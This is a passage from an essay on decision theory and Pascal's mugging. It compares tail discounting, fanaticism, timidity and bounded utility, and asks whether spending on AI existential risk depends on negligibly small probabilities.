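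A rule called tail discounting avoids this problem. The decision-maker ranks outcomes from worst to best, then ignores only those at the two ends whose combined probability is no higher than the threshold. Suppose AGI would be disastrous whenever it arrived, and worse the earlier it came, and that it has a one in 20,000 chance of arriving in each of the 80 quarters. With Buffon's threshold, the decision-maker ignores the two earliest quarters, which together have a one in 10,000 chance, and counts the other 78. That leaves a 0.39% probability of AGI. Dividing the 20 years into days would give almost exactly the same answer.

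Tail discounting has strange implications near the threshold. If one programme has a 0.0099% chance of saving 8 billion people and another has a 0.0101% chance of saving one person, someone who uses the rule with Buffon's threshold of 0.01% must prefer the second. The rule also doesn't prevent long-shot bets. Beckstead and Thomas note that, if value is unlimited, a large enough gain with a probability just above the threshold can still outweigh any certain gain.

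People who ignore small probabilities may also pay to restrict their own later choices. Kosonen shows this with lottery tickets, but it could happen to a funder too. Suppose a funder uses Buffon's threshold and gives AGI a one in 20,000 chance, which is low enough to ignore. There is a 0.5% chance that new evidence will raise the estimate to 1%, in which case the funder would start buying precautions. The funder currently considers that spending a waste, so it makes sense for it to pay a small fee now to make the spending impossible, even though it could simply decline to spend the money later.

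Small probabilities that many people ignore can also add up. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even though firing every system would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators can avoid this if each considers what the whole group could achieve. Similarly, a government could treat its 80 quarterly decisions about AGI as one decision covering 20 years. But then whether one operator should fire depends on whether other operators exist, even if they are far away and nobody can influence them.

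Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of a threshold for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to choices as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't help. A deliberately vague threshold might reduce some of these problems, but it would give no clear answer in the borderline cases where people most need one.

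### Recklessness, timidity or circular preferences

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty extends beyond thresholds. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. The next ticket has a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and each later one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Every exchange looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a less than one in 10^21 chance of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die at once.

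There are three ways to respond, and each has an unpleasant consequence. Beckstead and Thomas use "reckless", their word for fanatical, to describe someone who makes every exchange and stands by the result. A reckless funder would give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion, because the expected number saved is 10,000. The funder would make the same choice at a still smaller probability if the number of lives were large enough.

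A timid person refuses some exchange in the series, however much the next ticket offers. They might, for example, refuse to give up a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas argue against this with the example of a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. Engineers redesign it so that, when switched on, it saves 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it partly fails and saves 999. This is clearly better. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it partly fails, which is better again. After 1,000 such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to say that at least one of the redesigns was not an improvement.

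The remaining response is to accept each exchange but still prefer the first ticket to the last. This gives up transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the devil charges one cent for each exchange and one more cent to return the original ticket, the person ends up with the same ticket and $500.01 less, and has no reason to refuse the same exchanges again.

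### The case for fanaticism

Recklessness looks less foolish once a decision-maker considers how much good or harm might be happening elsewhere. Hayden Wilkinson used this idea to defend fanaticism in 2022, and Kosonen makes a closely related argument. For example, a decision-maker might have to choose between a safe option that saves one life for certain and a risky option that has a 28% chance of saving four. The number of lives saved on a distant planet, which nobody here can affect, is also uncertain.

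| Chance | Saved on the distant planet | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 24% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 24% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both options have a 24% chance of a total of two and a 24% chance of a total of three. The risky option has a 28% chance of a total of four, against 24% for the safe option, and a correspondingly lower chance of a total of one. It is therefore better overall, even for someone who dislikes risk. If events on the distant planet shouldn't affect the choice, the risky option must also be better without them. We can draw up the same kind of table for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives, and for any smaller probability, so the argument leads to fanaticism.

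In this example, the risky option succeeds exactly when the distant planet does worst. Wilkinson's own argument doesn't need that coincidence. He showed that if the amount of good elsewhere is uncertain enough and independent of the choice, the risky option can still give a better distribution of total good than the safe one. If so, there must be some particular amount of good elsewhere that would make the risky option better if people knew it. And a known, fixed amount of good in a distant place surely shouldn't affect what anyone does here.

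The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that these principles conflict with one another when gains have no upper limit. Suppose the coin game awards lives instead of dollars. A fanatic thinks the game is better than any finite number of lives, and so better than any result it could produce. An improved game that gives one extra life whatever happens is clearly better beforehand, but once the fanatic knows its result, a new round of the ordinary game looks better. Kosonen describes how someone could exploit this. The fanatic would pay $100 to exchange the known result for a new game, and would pay $50 in advance to prevent that exchange, even though refusing it would cost nothing.

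Kosonen concludes that the arguments for and against fanaticism are both strong and that neither side has won. But a fanatic doesn't have to pay every mugger. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a 2025 forum post, describes maximising expected utility for finite rewards and ignoring only infinite ones. For any finite reward, some probability is low enough to make paying a mistake. Bostrom's Pascal could have kept his wallet by giving the mugger's promise a probability below 1 in 10^18, which is not unreasonable when a stranger claims to have magic powers.

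### Putting a limit on value

Pascal can also refuse the mugger by holding that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If nothing is worth more to him than a trillion happy days, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day, which is less than the contents of his wallet are worth. This view, called bounded utility, is the orthodox position in decision theory because the standard axioms of expected utility require it.

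A limit on how good or bad outcomes can be is much less attractive as a view about ethics. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, two options depend on a coin toss. With option A, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings one hour of misery. With option B, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings two hours. If 10^10 years is close to the limit, A is better on this view, because the second hour of misery counts for more than all the extra years. A limit on how bad things can be gives worse results. If the suffering of 10 billion people is close to that limit, one person's second enjoyable day could outweigh an equal chance that the number of people suffering rises to 10^80.

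The value of helping people would also depend on distant events. If wonderful things had already happened in other galaxies, the world might be so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly improve it.

Bounded utility doesn't settle how much to spend on AI risk unless people know the limit. Suppose the $1,000 donation might reduce the chance of extinction by 10^−17, and a life is valued at $14.2 million. If the best possible future is worth 8 trillion lives, a thousand times the present population, the donation is worth at most about $1,100 and is roughly worth making. If the limit is 800 billion lives, the donation is worth at most about $110. Choosing the limit is therefore as hard as choosing a probability threshold, and affects the answer as much.

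### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people in AI safety don't rely on tiny probabilities. People who dismiss AI risk often compare it to Pascal's argument for believing in God, even if he probably doesn't exist, because heaven would be infinitely good. When Brennan asked people in AI safety for the chance of human extinction in the next decade, they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. Brennan's own estimate is about 1%, which is still an ordinary probability. About 1% of people in the United States are in prison, and about 1% of people have red hair. Nobody working on a malaria vaccine would give a noticeable chance that it will kill everyone.

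One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, improved the comparison by saying that the risk may be substantial but a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount. Brennan's figures are for the catastrophe, while the reader's point is about influence, so they can both be right. The earlier example of a $1 billion programme shows this, as it assumed a 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives and a programme that removes 1% of that danger.

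| Chance that AGI arrives | Chance that it causes extinction | Chance that the programme prevents extinction | Chance that $1,000 of the programme does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.4% | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| One in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, because people routinely deal with risks of that size. He thinks that one in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian and that one in 100 definitely doesn't. A 0.4% chance of AGI and a one in 25,000 chance of extinction are both above his threshold. But if AGI has a 0.4% chance of arriving, the $1 billion programme's chance of preventing extinction is already below it, and the $1,000 donation's chance is below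 it in every row. With Monton's threshold, only the donation's chance in the bottom row is small enough to ignore. With Buffon's, the programme's chance is small enough to ignore even if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving.

Lewis compares such risks with voting, aviation safety and asteroid defence. Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 330 million people. The vote then has an expected benefit of $3,300. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would have this reason to vote, although the voters together are certain to decide the result.

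Yudkowsky has similarly argued about AI that any large effort that either succeeds or fails can be divided into contributions that each have a tiny chance of making the difference. In his view, the reasoning is Pascalian only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success. This is the same solution as the one for the asteroid operators, and it has the same drawback, because one donor's reason to give then depends on what other donors could do.

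Safety standards for rare accidents are a weaker comparison. Floods kill about one in 8 million Americans each year, or around 40 people in a population of 330 million, so a government can be nearly sure that flood defences will save someone. Extinction would happen to everyone at once or not at all, so counting more people raises the number of deaths but not the probability. Voting is closer to the AI case because many people contribute to one result. But a voter knows which candidate their vote will help, while a donor can't be sure that safety work won't speed up the race to build AGI.

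Grouping contributions together does not make every precaution worthwhile. On the earlier figures, the $1 billion programme is worth its cost if the chance of AGI is 20% or 0.4%, even counting only people now alive. Someone can therefore support it without being a fanatic, provided they don't ignore probabilities as small as one in 2.5 million. If the chance of AGI is one in a million, the programme is worth its cost only when an enormous number of future people are counted, and the case for it then relies on a one in 10 billion chance of saving them.
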